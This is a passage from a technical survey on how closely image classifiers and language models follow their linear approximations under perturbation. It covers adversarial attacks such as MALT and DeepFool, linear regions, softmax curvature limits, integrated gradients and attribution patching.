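These directions were general, but a practical method uses its own, so Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested the linear approximation along the exact step that ODIN takes. They used four ImageNet classifiers, the 1,000 validation images and another 1,000 images from outside ImageNet. ODIN divides the logits by a large number, here 1,000, before applying the softmax. This makes the logarithm of its confidence score almost exactly linear in the logits, so nearly all of the linearisation error comes from the encoder.

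Along ODIN's direction, the median departure scale at 10% tolerance was between 0.015 and 0.13 grey levels, depending on the classifier and the image set. ODIN's step was longer than the departure scale for every image with the two ResNets and for at least 93% of images with the other two classifiers. In the median image, the log score changed by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, but the change had the predicted sign in at least 97.8% of images.

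ODIN depends mainly on the sign of the change in the classifier's confidence, since its step is meant to raise that confidence and almost always does. The same gradient would poorly predict the size of the increase. As with FGSM, the method's success is therefore weak evidence that its steps are small enough for the linear prediction to be accurate.

### Evidence that networks are nearly linear at larger sizes

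Other researchers have described networks as close to linear under perturbations of several grey levels. Cubuk and colleagues plotted the logits for one training image under a growing perturbation and found that they closely matched the linear prediction when the perturbation was small. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) make a stronger claim in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that a ReLU network, which is exactly linear very close to an image and highly nonlinear far away, is "almost linear" in between, at the typical distance of adversarial examples.

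Their attack, MALT, depends on this. To change an image's label, an attacker has to choose which of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes to target. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, targets the nine with the highest logits. MALT takes the 100 with the highest logits, divides each one's logit gap by the length of the gap's gradient, and targets the nine with the smallest ratios. Each ratio is the distance estimate from the previous section, computed once at the original image. A multi-step attack then perturbs the image toward the chosen classes.

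On five ImageNet classifiers, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on a few more, which lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points. It also ran about five times faster, mainly because it left out the other attacks in AutoAttack's collection. MALT's success shows that the ranking of classes is still useful at a distance of four grey levels. It is little evidence of how accurate the linear prediction is, because the ranking would be the same if every gap closed at half the predicted speed.

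Melamed and colleagues also tested linearity directly, on two adversarially trained classifiers. They moved each image up to an ℓ∞ distance of 4 grey levels for ImageNet, or 8 for CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32 by 32 images. At each of 100 points along the way they computed

α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

the change in the gradient as a fraction of its original length, where N is the network's output and v the perturbation so far. This fraction was very small for random perturbations. For perturbations along the gradient it was larger and varied more between images. In a separate comparison, they plotted the logits of several images on the way to an adversarial example, and the curves closely resembled the straight lines of the linear prediction.

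They support these plots with a theorem about a much simpler case, two-layer networks with a smooth activation function whose slope never gets close to zero, trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace. Training adjusts only the first layer. No training example has a component perpendicular to the subspace, so the weights' components in those directions keep their random starting values. In high dimensions these random values average out, so a perturbation perpendicular to the subspace changes the gradient in the off-subspace directions by only a small fraction. The theorem describes what happens as the number of dimensions grows and doesn't give a distance for any particular network. It also doesn't cover deep networks or ordinary ReLU units.

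### Why the findings differ

Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In random directions, the linear prediction can have a large relative error even when the gradient is nearly constant. The predicted response to a random perturbation v is typically only ‖∇N(x)‖‖v‖/√d, as the previous section showed. The error can be as large as α‖∇N(x)‖‖v‖, where α is the largest relative change in the gradient between x and x + v, so it can reach α√d times the predicted response. For an ImageNet image √d is 388, so a gradient change of 1% can produce an error 3.9 times the size of the predicted response if the change points along v. The low values of α for random perturbations are therefore consistent with the short departure scales that Szymkowiak and colleagues found.

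The linear prediction is largest along the gradient, where a 1% change in the gradient causes an error of at most 1%. The test along the gradient is therefore the more informative of the two, and Melamed and colleagues found larger changes in it. Its perturbations may also have been smaller than they appear. Melamed and colleagues describe scaling the gradient until its ℓ∞ norm was 4 grey levels, rather than taking its sign, so only the largest entry changes by the full amount. If the entries followed a bell curve, the root-mean-square change would be about 0.8 grey levels, or less if a few pixels dominated.

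In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured the linearisation error of the loss for CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over 512 test images. They started each perturbation with a change of 8 grey levels, up or down, in every input value, then set a growing share of the entries back to zero. This shortens the perturbation in ℓ2 but leaves its ℓ∞ norm at 8 grey levels. The error depended strongly on the ℓ2 length in both an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one, so an ℓ∞ radius alone doesn't determine whether the linear prediction will hold. The second-order Taylor term suggests why, since for a given direction it grows with the square of the ℓ2 length.

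In the same experiment, the error was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones. These errors are absolute, in units of loss, so they don't establish that random perturbations are safer. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses the same absolute measure. A random perturbation has a small predicted effect, so even a small absolute error can exceed it. A network with a small gradient can also have a small absolute error because its loss hardly changes. Departure scales avoid both problems by dividing the error by the predicted change, but they can make a trivial error look serious when that prediction is close to zero. The absolute error matters when checking whether a loss will stay below some limit, and the relative error matters when comparing the effects of many small changes.

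*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained Swin transformer, the same type of network as MALT's ImageNet classifier. For pairs of random perturbations of up to 4 grey levels, it measured how far the loss at a point between them was from the value on a straight line. The average squared error was about 430 times smaller in the adversarially trained network, so the error itself was about 21 times smaller. But the average gradient was 93 times shorter. By this rough comparison, the adversarially trained network was no closer to linear in random directions relative to the size of its gradient. A few images dominate these averages, so the exact factors are unreliable.

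In the most curved direction, the same study found that adversarial training reduced the ratio of curvature to gradient length from around 10,000 to about 2. An adversarially trained network can therefore be much closer to linear than an ordinary one in its most curved directions without being much closer in random directions. This may be why the logits in Melamed and colleagues' plots look so straight.

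Differences in tolerance account for some of the remaining gap. Melamed and colleagues judged linearity from plots and set no threshold. A logit that rises steadily to 70% of its predicted change looks close to linear on a plot, but its size ratio is 0.49, which is outside even the 50% tolerance.

Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested encoders adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4 grey levels. Along random directions, the median departure scale was 0.38 to 0.77 grey levels at 10% tolerance and 1.3 to 2.4 at 50%. In ordinary encoders, the response departs from its linear prediction much sooner along the most sensitive directions than along random ones. If the same is true after adversarial training, the logits should be far from their linear predictions well before an adversarial perturbation reaches 4 grey levels. The plots instead show them staying close, and this conflict is unresolved.

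A possible explanation is that a logit gap depends on only one component of the embedding's movement, which may follow its prediction while the other components deviate from theirs. Results from ordinary classifiers give this some support. The first step of DeepFool usually goes beyond the departure scale but still closes the logit gap by a median of 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, although these steps are only about a tenth of a grey level long. Settling the question would require measuring the size ratio of the logit gaps in adversarially trained classifiers, along adversarial directions and out to 4 grey levels, which neither group reports.

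## Why does the prediction get worse as the perturbation grows?

A linear prediction uses the Jacobian at the starting point for the whole perturbation, but the Jacobian changes along the way. The straight line from x to x + δ consists of the points x + tδ, with t running from 0 to 1, and at each of them the output moves at the rate J(x + tδ)δ. Adding up these rates gives the exact response:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ)δ dt.

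Subtracting the linear prediction J(x)δ leaves the linearisation error:

error = ∫₀¹ [J(x + tδ) − J(x)]δ dt.

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to the network. It also holds for ReLU networks, because the line crosses only finitely many region edges and the output is continuous at each of them.

The toy network from the first section illustrates the identity. Between 0 and 2, its slope is 2 for a distance of 0.4, −1 for a distance of 1, and 3 for the last 0.6. The response is therefore 0.8 − 1 + 1.8 = 1.6, while the linear prediction uses a slope of 2 throughout and gives 4.

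The Jacobian changes because ReLU units switch on and off and because smooth activation functions are curved. If the output is a loss, the softmax also adds curvature.

### Region edges

The ℓ2 distance from x to the nearest edge of its linear region is the smallest value of |h(x)| / ‖∇h(x)‖ over all units, where h(x) is a unit's input (see the first section). This distance is typically shorter when the edges are packed more densely.

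Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a network with random weights, the average number of regions that a line segment crosses is proportional to its length times the number of units. A unit switches on or off only where its input passes through zero, and in a randomly initialised network that input does not oscillate enough to do so many times. In principle the number of regions could be much larger and grow exponentially with depth, since each layer can divide every region that the previous layers produced, and N units have 2^N possible on/off patterns.

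Their experiments with small fully connected MNIST networks gave a similar result after training. At initialisation, the number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image almost equalled the number of units, N. It dipped slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to its initial value throughout. The average distance to the nearest region edge stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N. For a network with 192 units, that is an ℓ2 distance of 0.002 to 0.008, or about 0.02 to 0.07 grey levels per pixel when spread evenly over the image, if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

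Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, studied the regions in a ball around an image instead of along a line. Their algorithm finds the C units that might switch somewhere in the ball, which therefore contains at most 2^C regions. In tiny networks that told zeros from fours in 6 by 6 images, the number of training images whose surrounding ball lay inside a single region almost always grew during training. Training therefore tends to push region edges away from the training images, at least in networks of this size.

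Even so, edges must be extremely dense in a large network. ResNet-50 has nearly ten million ReLU units on a 224 by 224 image. If Hanin and Rolnick's rule held for it, the nearest edge would be less than a millionth of a grey level away, whereas the network's median departure scale along random directions is 0.15 grey levels at 10% tolerance. The rule comes from much smaller networks and may be far off here, but the gap is so wide that the linear prediction must stay within tolerance across a great many edges.

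A linear prediction can stay accurate beyond the edge of a linear region because the gradient usually changes little there. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. From each of 1,000 test images, they followed 100 random directions for about 0.9 grey levels and listed every region they entered. In each region they computed the gradient of the gap between the two highest logits and compared its direction with the gradient's direction at the image. The directions were very similar, though slightly less so in networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations during training. Zhang and Wu caution that the similarity falls quickly as networks get deeper. Earlier research found that gradients in very deep networks can vary from point to point almost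 like white noise.

The distance to the nearest edge is also a worst case, and a region can extend much farther in other directions. Zhang and Wu searched each test image's own region for the points that the network was most likely to assign to each of the ten digits. In the networks without batch normalisation or dropout, the farthest of these points was on average more than 100 grey levels from the image. In one of those networks, the average region contained points from 8.8 of the ten classes. The linear prediction is therefore exact in some directions all the way from one digit to another.

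Some crossings change the gradient more than others. Kim and Kim (2018) proved in *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* that in wide networks with random weights, the largest jumps in the gradient occur when a unit in the narrowest layer switches. They also trained MNIST networks whose last hidden layer was the narrowest and tracked the gap between two logits along lines from fours to nines. When the last layer had 50 units, it accounted for 7% of the crossings, but its average jump was about five times as large as those in the first two layers. The number of crossings multiplied by the average jump was similar for all four layers, so the small jumps matter as much as the large ones because there are more of them.

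The path integral shows how jumps turn into error. Suppose the slope along a line changes by s₁, s₂ and so on at distances t₁, t₂ and so on. After a distance η, the error is

s₁(η − t₁) + s₂(η − t₂) + …,

with one term for each edge already crossed. The contribution of each jump grows in proportion to the distance travelled since its edge. For the toy network at 2, the sum is −3(1.6) + 4(0.6) = −2.4, as before.

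If the perturbation crosses region edges often and at even intervals, the error grows smoothly. It grows as η² when the jumps in slope mostly have the same sign. When their signs are random and independent, the jumps mostly cancel, and the typical error grows as η^1.5. A ReLU network therefore behaves much like a smooth one over a perturbation that crosses thousands of edges, even though its second derivative is zero inside every region.

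### Curvature

In a smooth network, the Jacobian changes continuously. Let u be a direction of length 1. At a distance t along u, the output moves with velocity

J(x + tu)u = J(x)u + tH[u, u] + (t²/2)K[u, u, u] + …,

where H collects the second derivatives at x and K the third. Integrating from 0 to η gives the response:

f(x + ηu) − f(x) = ηJ(x)u + (η²/2)H[u, u] + (η³/6)K[u, u, u] + ….

Adding the quadratic term to the linear prediction leaves an error of length at most Mη³/6 if the third derivative along the line has length at most M.

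Dividing the quadratic term by the linear one gives the relative error for a small perturbation:

(η/2) × ‖H[u, u]‖ / ‖J(x)u‖.

By this estimate, the error reaches 10% of the prediction at η = 0.2‖J(x)u‖/‖H[u, u]‖. A large first derivative extends the linear range only if the second derivative doesn't grow with it. Along the leading singular direction of the encoders in the previous section, J(x)u is more than 100 times its typical length, but the prediction fails at a smaller η than along random directions. So the higher derivatives along that direction must exceed their typical size by an even larger factor.

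Errors along u and −u mostly cancel in the size ratio because reversing u changes the sign of the linear term J(x)u but not of the quadratic term H[u, u]. The ratio therefore differs from 1 only in proportion to η². Szymkowiak and colleagues point out that for a step with a fixed sign, such as DeepFool's, the difference is generally proportional to η.

### The softmax in the loss

Cross-entropy is curved even when the logits are exactly linear, as the two-class example in the first section showed. For a correct class y it equals

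−z_y + log Σ exp(z_k),

where the z are the logits and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes and equal logits, lowering the correct logit by s relative to the other changes the loss from log 2 to log(1 + eˢ). The next table compares this with Taylor approximations that use more and more derivatives at s = 0.

| Highest power of s | Approximate loss at s = 2 | Approximate loss at s = 4 |
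|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear prediction) | 1.69 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 4.69 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 3.36 |
| 6 | 2.13 | 4.78 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 3.06 |
| True loss | 2.13 | 4.02 |

At s = 2, adding terms brings the approximation closer to the true loss. At s = 4, adding terms eventually makes the approximation swing more and more widely around the true loss. The change occurs at s = π, although nothing unusual happens to the loss there.

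Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, generalises this limit. Suppose that for a step of length s, each logit changes linearly, from z_k to z_k + a_k s. Let Δ be the largest of the rates a_k minus the smallest. Sao proves that the Taylor series of the loss converges at least up to a step length of

π/Δ.

The proof uses complex numbers because a Taylor series converges only as far as the function's nearest singularity, which may be at a complex point. For real s, the sum of exponentials is positive, so its logarithm is defined. For complex s with imaginary part q, each exponential is an arrow in the plane at an angle of a_k q, and the loss has a singularity where the arrows add up to zero. Their angles span at most Δ|q|. While this is less than π, all the arrows point into the same half of the plane and can't cancel, so any singularity is at least π/Δ from the point of expansion.

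For two classes with a logit gap of m, the exact limit on the perturbation's length is √(m² + π²)/Δ, where Δ is the rate at which the perturbation closes the gap per unit of length. The classifier in the second section had a gap of 6.9, and a perturbation could close it at a rate of 10, so the limit is 0.76. A perturbation of length 1 exceeds this limit. At that length, adding the quadratic term raises the predicted loss from 0.011 to only about 0.06, but the true loss is 3.1.

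Sao's paper concerns changes to a network's weights during training, but its derivation assumes only that the logits change linearly with the step. It therefore also applies to an input perturbation if a_k is the k-th entry of J(x)u. In the experiments, Sao trained six small networks and then took one gradient step of varying length. No network lost accuracy when the step was shorter than π/Δ, and most began to fail between one and ten times that length. These experiments changed only the weights, so it would take a separate test to show whether the threshold is useful for input perturbations.

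The limit π/Δ marks where adding more derivatives stops helping, so it also differs from a departure scale. The linear prediction can be poor well before that limit. In the table, it is already 0.43 too low at s = 2, which is inside the limit.

Transformers also use softmax inside attention, and the same kind of limit applies to the attention scores. In a two-layer transformer that Sao trained on small images of digits, the limit from attention was about 20 times larger than the limit from the output softmax, so attention never set the overall limit. This result is also for weight changes, and the model was very small.

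The short linear ranges in the previous section must come from inside the encoders, not from the loss's softmax, because those measurements used the encoders' embeddings.

### Speed and steadiness

Along random directions, the embedding first moves farther than predicted and later not as far. Szymkowiak and colleagues traced both effects to the velocity J(x + tu)u, which equals the linear prediction per unit of distance at t = 0. They split the size ratio exactly into two factors:

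size ratio = speed factor × steadiness.

The speed factor is the embedding's mean squared speed along the path divided by its squared speed at the start. Steadiness is the squared distance between the path's endpoints divided by the squared distance the embedding would cover in a straight line at the path's root-mean-square speed. Both factors average over the chosen directions. Steadiness is at most 1, and equals 1 only if the velocity is constant. The embedding therefore has to speed up to end farther from its start than the linear prediction does, and if it turns while keeping its initial speed, it falls short of the predicted distance.

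For the toy network's move to 2, the mean squared speed is (4 × 0.4 + 1 × 1 + 9 × 0.6)/2 = 4. This equals the squared speed at the start, so the speed factor is 1. The steadiness is (1.6/2)²/4 = 0.16. The shortfall comes entirely from unsteady movement, mainly the stretch where the output moves backwards.

The researchers measured both factors in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S/16 and DINOv2, using 250 images and 512 random directions. The speed factor peaked at 2.1 or 3.7 grey levels, depending on the encoder, with peak values between 2.3 and 6.3, and was still above 1 at 66 grey levels. Over the same range, steadiness fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. The velocity's average cosine with the starting velocity dropped below 0.5 at about 0.3 grey levels in the three label-trained encoders and at 0.6 in DINOv2. By 2.7 grey levels it was below 0.1 in all four, so the embedding was moving almost at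 right angles to its original direction.

The overshoot therefore occurs because the embedding speeds up, and it ends because the path keeps turning. In the median image, the mean squared speed is still more than twice its starting value when the size ratio falls back to 1. The Jacobian predicts the right distance at that point only because the extra speed and the turning happen to offset each other.

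Most of the error in direction is already present in early layers, while the large overshoot develops near the output. When Szymkowiak and colleagues treated the output of each layer as the embedding, they found that the response lost its predicted direction at similar perturbation sizes in all layers after the first few blocks. But size ratios above 2 appeared only in the last layers of ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S/16 and DINOv2.

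They did not measure speed and steadiness along the leading singular direction, where the response undershoots from the start. One likely reason for the undershoot is that this direction is chosen because the embedding is most sensitive to it at x. As the Jacobian changes, another direction is likely to become the most sensitive, and the response along the original one then slows down. The response along directions with low sensitivity at x has more room to speed up, which fits the finding that it overshoots.

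### What training does to the linear range

These changes in velocity result largely from training. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared three trained encoders with untrained networks of the same design. The table gives median departure scales, in grey levels, at 10% tolerance.

| Encoder | Random directions, untrained | Random directions, trained | Leading singular direction, untrained | Leading singular direction, trained |
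|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | 13.2 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | 6.9 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.007 or less |

Along random directions, the departure scales of the untrained networks differ by a factor of about 50, but after training they differ by a factor of 1.3. Architecture alone therefore can't account for the short linear range, since two of these designs have a long one before training.

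Most of the drop in the departure scale happens early in training. The researchers trained another ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet for 128 epochs, or passes through the training data, and measured its response on 256 images at various points during training. For the first third of an epoch, the median departure scale stayed above 13 grey levels, and the response usually undershot the prediction. By 0.64 epochs, the scale had fallen to 5.1 grey levels, and the size ratio rose above the tolerance in 93% of images, up from 16% at 0.32 epochs. The scale was 1.4 grey levels at the end of the first epoch and 0.17 at the end of training.

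In CIFAR-10 ResNets with 8 to 218 layers, the departure scale at initialisation was inversely proportional to the number of layers, so an untrained network with twice as many layers stayed close to its linear prediction for half the distance. After training, the departure scale was nearly the same at every depth.

The training labels also affect how close a network is to linear. Szymkowiak and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another on the same images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising each image. Both fitted their training labels, the second one perfectly. The size ratio rose above the tolerance in 85% of test images for the network trained on correct labels and in none for the other, whose median departure scale was 2.5 times as long. The network trained on shuffled labels was therefore closer to linear around test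 images, even though memorising arbitrary labels might seem to require a more irregular function.

Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, left the response to correct labels much the same. The size ratio exceeded the tolerance in 92% of images, and shuffling the labels again removed the overshoot. The overshoot therefore does not require kinks in the activation function.

However, shuffled labels had a less consistent effect on networks that had already learned from correct ones. The researchers continued training the three trained ImageNet encoders on 1,000 images with shuffled labels. The departure scale stayed at 0.15 grey levels for ResNet-50, roughly doubled for ConvNeXt-T and rose to 0.78 for ViT-S/16. The overshoot persisted in all three. It is still unclear why training on correct labels shortens the linear range.

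### Theory of random networks

Networks with random weights are provably close to linear over distances long enough for an adversarial attack. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that, for most such networks whose layers narrow with depth and most inputs x of dimension d, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of order ‖x‖/√d changes the predicted class. Gradient descent with small enough steps finds this perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to a wide range of layer widths. It proves that the network is almost linear over the required distance, even though the gradient can jump at any edge between linear regions, and that the error shrinks as the layers get wider.

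Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for convolutional networks with smooth activation functions. The network has one output, whose sign determines the class. The argument combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability for random weights:

- The output at x has absolute value at most a.
- The gradient at x has length at least C.
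- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C, in whichever direction brings the output toward zero, changes the output by at least 2C/3 × 2a/C = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. A more technical version of the argument shows that a single gradient step is enough to flip it. The third fact, combined with the path integral, also limits the error of the linear prediction along the gradient to a third of the predicted change.

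Measurements on untrained encoders broadly agree with this theory. The length ‖x‖/√d is the image's root-mean-square pixel value, typically about 0.5. At 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of that length has a root-mean-square size of a third of a grey level. Untrained ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16 stay within 10% tolerance beyond this size, even along their leading singular directions. ResNet-50 does not, but it stays within 50% tolerance up to 1.2 grey levels. The comparison is rough because the theorems have unspecified constant factors and assume fixed depth, while the measured linear range of untrained ResNets shrinks with depth.

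The theorems no longer apply after training, and their conclusion about the gradient often fails too. In trained ImageNet classifiers, DeepFool's first step toward the decision boundary has a median length of 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels. This step usually goes beyond the departure scale, which has a median of at most 0.04 grey levels in the same direction.

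## What is gained by splitting a known change into small steps?

A linear prediction goes wrong because the Jacobian changes between x and x + δ. A natural remedy is to cut the line into K equal pieces, compute a fresh Jacobian at the start of each piece, and add up the K linear predictions:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Σ J(x + (k − 1)δ/K) δ/K, with k running from 1 to K.

With K = 1 this is the ordinary linear prediction. As K grows, the sum approaches the path integral, which is exact. The starting points depend only on x and δ, so a poor prediction on one piece doesn't shift the starting point of the next, and the errors add up. Other stepping methods lack this advantage. *A Framework for Approximating Perturbed Optimal Control Problems* (Link and Ebbighausen, 2024) adjusts a spacecraft's steering plan in small steps as the spacecraft's physical parameters change. Each step starts from the approximate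 plan from the previous step, so errors compound, and beyond some number of steps, adding more doesn't help.

When the change δ is known, running the network at x + δ gives the exact response in a single forward pass. Summing gradients over K small steps is worthwhile only if it provides something more, such as each input's share of the response or estimates for many different changes at once.

### How fast the error shrinks

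Suppose the gradient of a single output changes by at most L₂ per unit of distance along the line. At a distance s into a piece, it differs from its starting value by at most L₂s. Adding this up over a piece of length h gives an error of at most L₂h²/2. There are K pieces of length ‖δ‖/K, so the total error is at most

L₂‖δ‖²/(2K).

Doubling the number of steps halves this bound. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives the same bound for gradients at the end of each piece.

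Gradients at the middle of each piece do better for the same cost. If the gradient changes at a steady rate, the midpoint value is too high on one half of the piece by as much as it is too low on the other, and the two errors cancel. The remaining error depends on how much the Hessian changes. If that change is at most L₃ per unit of distance, the total error is at most

L₃‖δ‖³/(24K²).

Another option is to keep the gradient at the start of each piece and add the quadratic Taylor term. This leaves an error of at most L₃h³/6 per piece, and

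L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²)

in total. The rate is the same as for midpoints, but the constant is four times larger and each step needs a second-derivative calculation.

The two-class loss log(1 + eˢ) illustrates these rates. It rises by 3.325 between s = 0 and s = 4. The Taylor series at s = 0 doesn't converge at s = 4, but splitting works over any distance because each piece has its own expansion.

| Steps K | Error, start-of-step gradients | Error, midpoint gradients | Error, start-of-step gradients plus quadratic term |
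|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.325 | 0.198 | 0.675 |
| 2 | −0.563 | 0.042 | 0.147 |
| 4 | −0.261 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| 8 | −0.125 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Doubling K roughly halves the error in the first column and divides it by about four in the other two.

### Steps across kinks

The toy network from the first section has kinks instead of curvature. Its slope is 2 up to t = 0.4, −1 from there to t = 1.4, and 3 after that. Its true value at t = 2 is 1.6.

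| Steps K | Slopes at the start of each step | Estimate at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, −1, −1, 3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, 3, 3 | 2 |

A step's estimate is wrong only if the step contains a kink, and it leaves out the jump in slope multiplied by the distance from the kink to the end of the step. With four steps, the estimate leaves out −3 × 0.1 for the kink at 0.4 and 4 × 0.1 for the kink at 1.4, so it is 0.1 too low. With K steps, each step has length 2/K and the sizes of the jumps add up to 7, so the error is at most 14/K. Adding steps lowers this bound but can still increase the error. Seven steps give a larger error than four, because with four steps the two kinks happen to be equally far from the ends of their steps and their errors mostly cancel.

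Adding the quadratic term changes none of these estimates, because the function is linear around each starting point and its second derivative there is zero. Using the gradient at each step's midpoint changes the estimates to −2, 2 and 1.5 for one, two and four steps, but the error still shrinks only as 1/K once each step is short enough to contain at most one kink.

A large ReLU network behaves much like a smooth one over a step that crosses thousands of kinks. Midpoint gradients capture the resulting effective curvature because they are taken beyond some of the kinks, but the quadratic term still misses it.

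### Integrated gradients

The best-known use of the path sum is integrated gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for dividing a network's output among its inputs. It follows a straight line from an uninformative baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. Input i receives the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line,

where F is the output of interest. With a finite number of gradients, these scores are the same products that make up the path sum, grouped by input instead of by step. If the average is exact, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A plain saliency map lacks it.

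*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives 20 to 300 as the typical number of steps, but some applications use more. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty about its answers, averages over 128 baselines and uses 512 points for most of them and 2,048 for the last five.

Completeness also provides a test of whether the steps are small enough. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′) equals the numerical error of the path sum. Checking the gap takes only two forward passes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, advises adding steps until the gap is below 5%.

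Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured this gap for InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, on about 40,000 photographs. With equally spaced steps, the average gap was 71% at 16 steps, 37% at 32, 17% at 64 and 6.6% at 128. The gap roughly halved each time the number of steps first doubled, then fell somewhat faster. The path is much longer than those in earlier sections. A typical photograph is about 128 grey levels from black in root-mean-square terms, so even with 128 steps, each step is about one grey level.

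The gradient changes fastest about a tenth of the way from black to the photograph, where the image becomes bright enough for the classifier to recognise. Swain and Singhi used 200 images to estimate this rate of change along the path, then chose the step spacing that minimised the error bound and applied it to every image. This reduced the gap from 71% to 40% at 16 steps but made almost no difference at 128. Uneven steps reduce only the numerical error, because the exact integral along a fixed path doesn't depend on the spacing.

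Scores for individual inputs can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because scores that are too high can offset others that are too low. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* measured this error on three CIFAR-10 networks made of ReLU layers. The gradient of such a network is constant between kinks, so the researchers computed the exact scores by locating every kink on the line and weighting each piece's gradient by the piece's length. The usual approximation, with enough steps to make the total about right, gave scores that differed from the exact ones by an average of 24% to 45%, depending on the network.

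The same networks had on average between about 2,600 and 14,000 pieces per line, but far fewer gradients were enough for a good approximation. Using the gradient at the start of each step, the approximation came reliably within 5% of the exact scores after an average of 137 to 269 steps. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, needed an average of 92 to 223. These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps. As in the toy network, accuracy did not improve steadily with more steps. Five steps could give an excellent answer when four or six gave a poor one, so the researchers counted a result only if it stayed within 5% as they added more steps.

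### Activation patching and attribution patching

Researchers who study language models often want to measure the effect of one internal component, such as a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between words. A common test case is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the names. In activation patching, researchers copy the component's activation from one prompt to the other and measure the change in the model's score for the right answer.

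Let F(a) be the score as a function of a component's activation a, with the rest of the input unchanged. If the activation differs by δ between the two prompts, the true effect is F(a + δ) − F(a). Measuring this effect takes a separate forward pass for each component. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons, and current models have far more.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed the linear prediction ∇F(a)·δ as a substitute for activation patching. Two forward passes record the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component at once. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used the same three passes to score every connection between components. Keeping only the highest-scoring connections identified the parts of a model responsible for a task better than existing automated methods,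 which relied on activation patching.

The linear prediction can also assign a low score to a component with a large effect, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens. First, the softmax inside attention can be nearly flat at the starting point, so the gradient is close to zero even though the full change would redirect the attention. Second, a component can affect the answer through several routes whose contributions nearly cancel, so a small error in one route dominates the total. The paper's modified method treats each problem separately.

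### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a more general correction, the quadratic Taylor term ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the score with respect to the component's activation. Writing out H would be impractical for a large activation, but the correction needs only the product Hδ:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient g = ∇F(a), keeping the record of how g depends on a.
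2. Form the single number g·δ and differentiate it with respect to a. The result is Hδ.
3. Take half the dot product of δ with Hδ and add it to the linear prediction.

The multi-step version divides δ into K equal parts and applies the one-step correction at the start of each, with δ/K in place of δ. Its error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), as derived above. L₃ is unknown in practice, so Zhang and Wang estimated it for each attention head from the Hessian at three points along the path, which can miss the Hessian's largest change. For the one-step correction, the resulting bound held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B.

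They also define a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the linear prediction:

|δᵀHδ| / (2|∇F(a)·δ|).

A score near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, an open research model. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of these components, including 89% of those whose linear prediction was off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only flagged components, but computing the score takes the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so flagging can save compute only when it is followed by a multi-step correction, which needs more compute.

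For example, one attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words has a true effect of 0.77 on the name task, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.17 and ranks the head 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th, recovering about 40% of the missing effect. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold.

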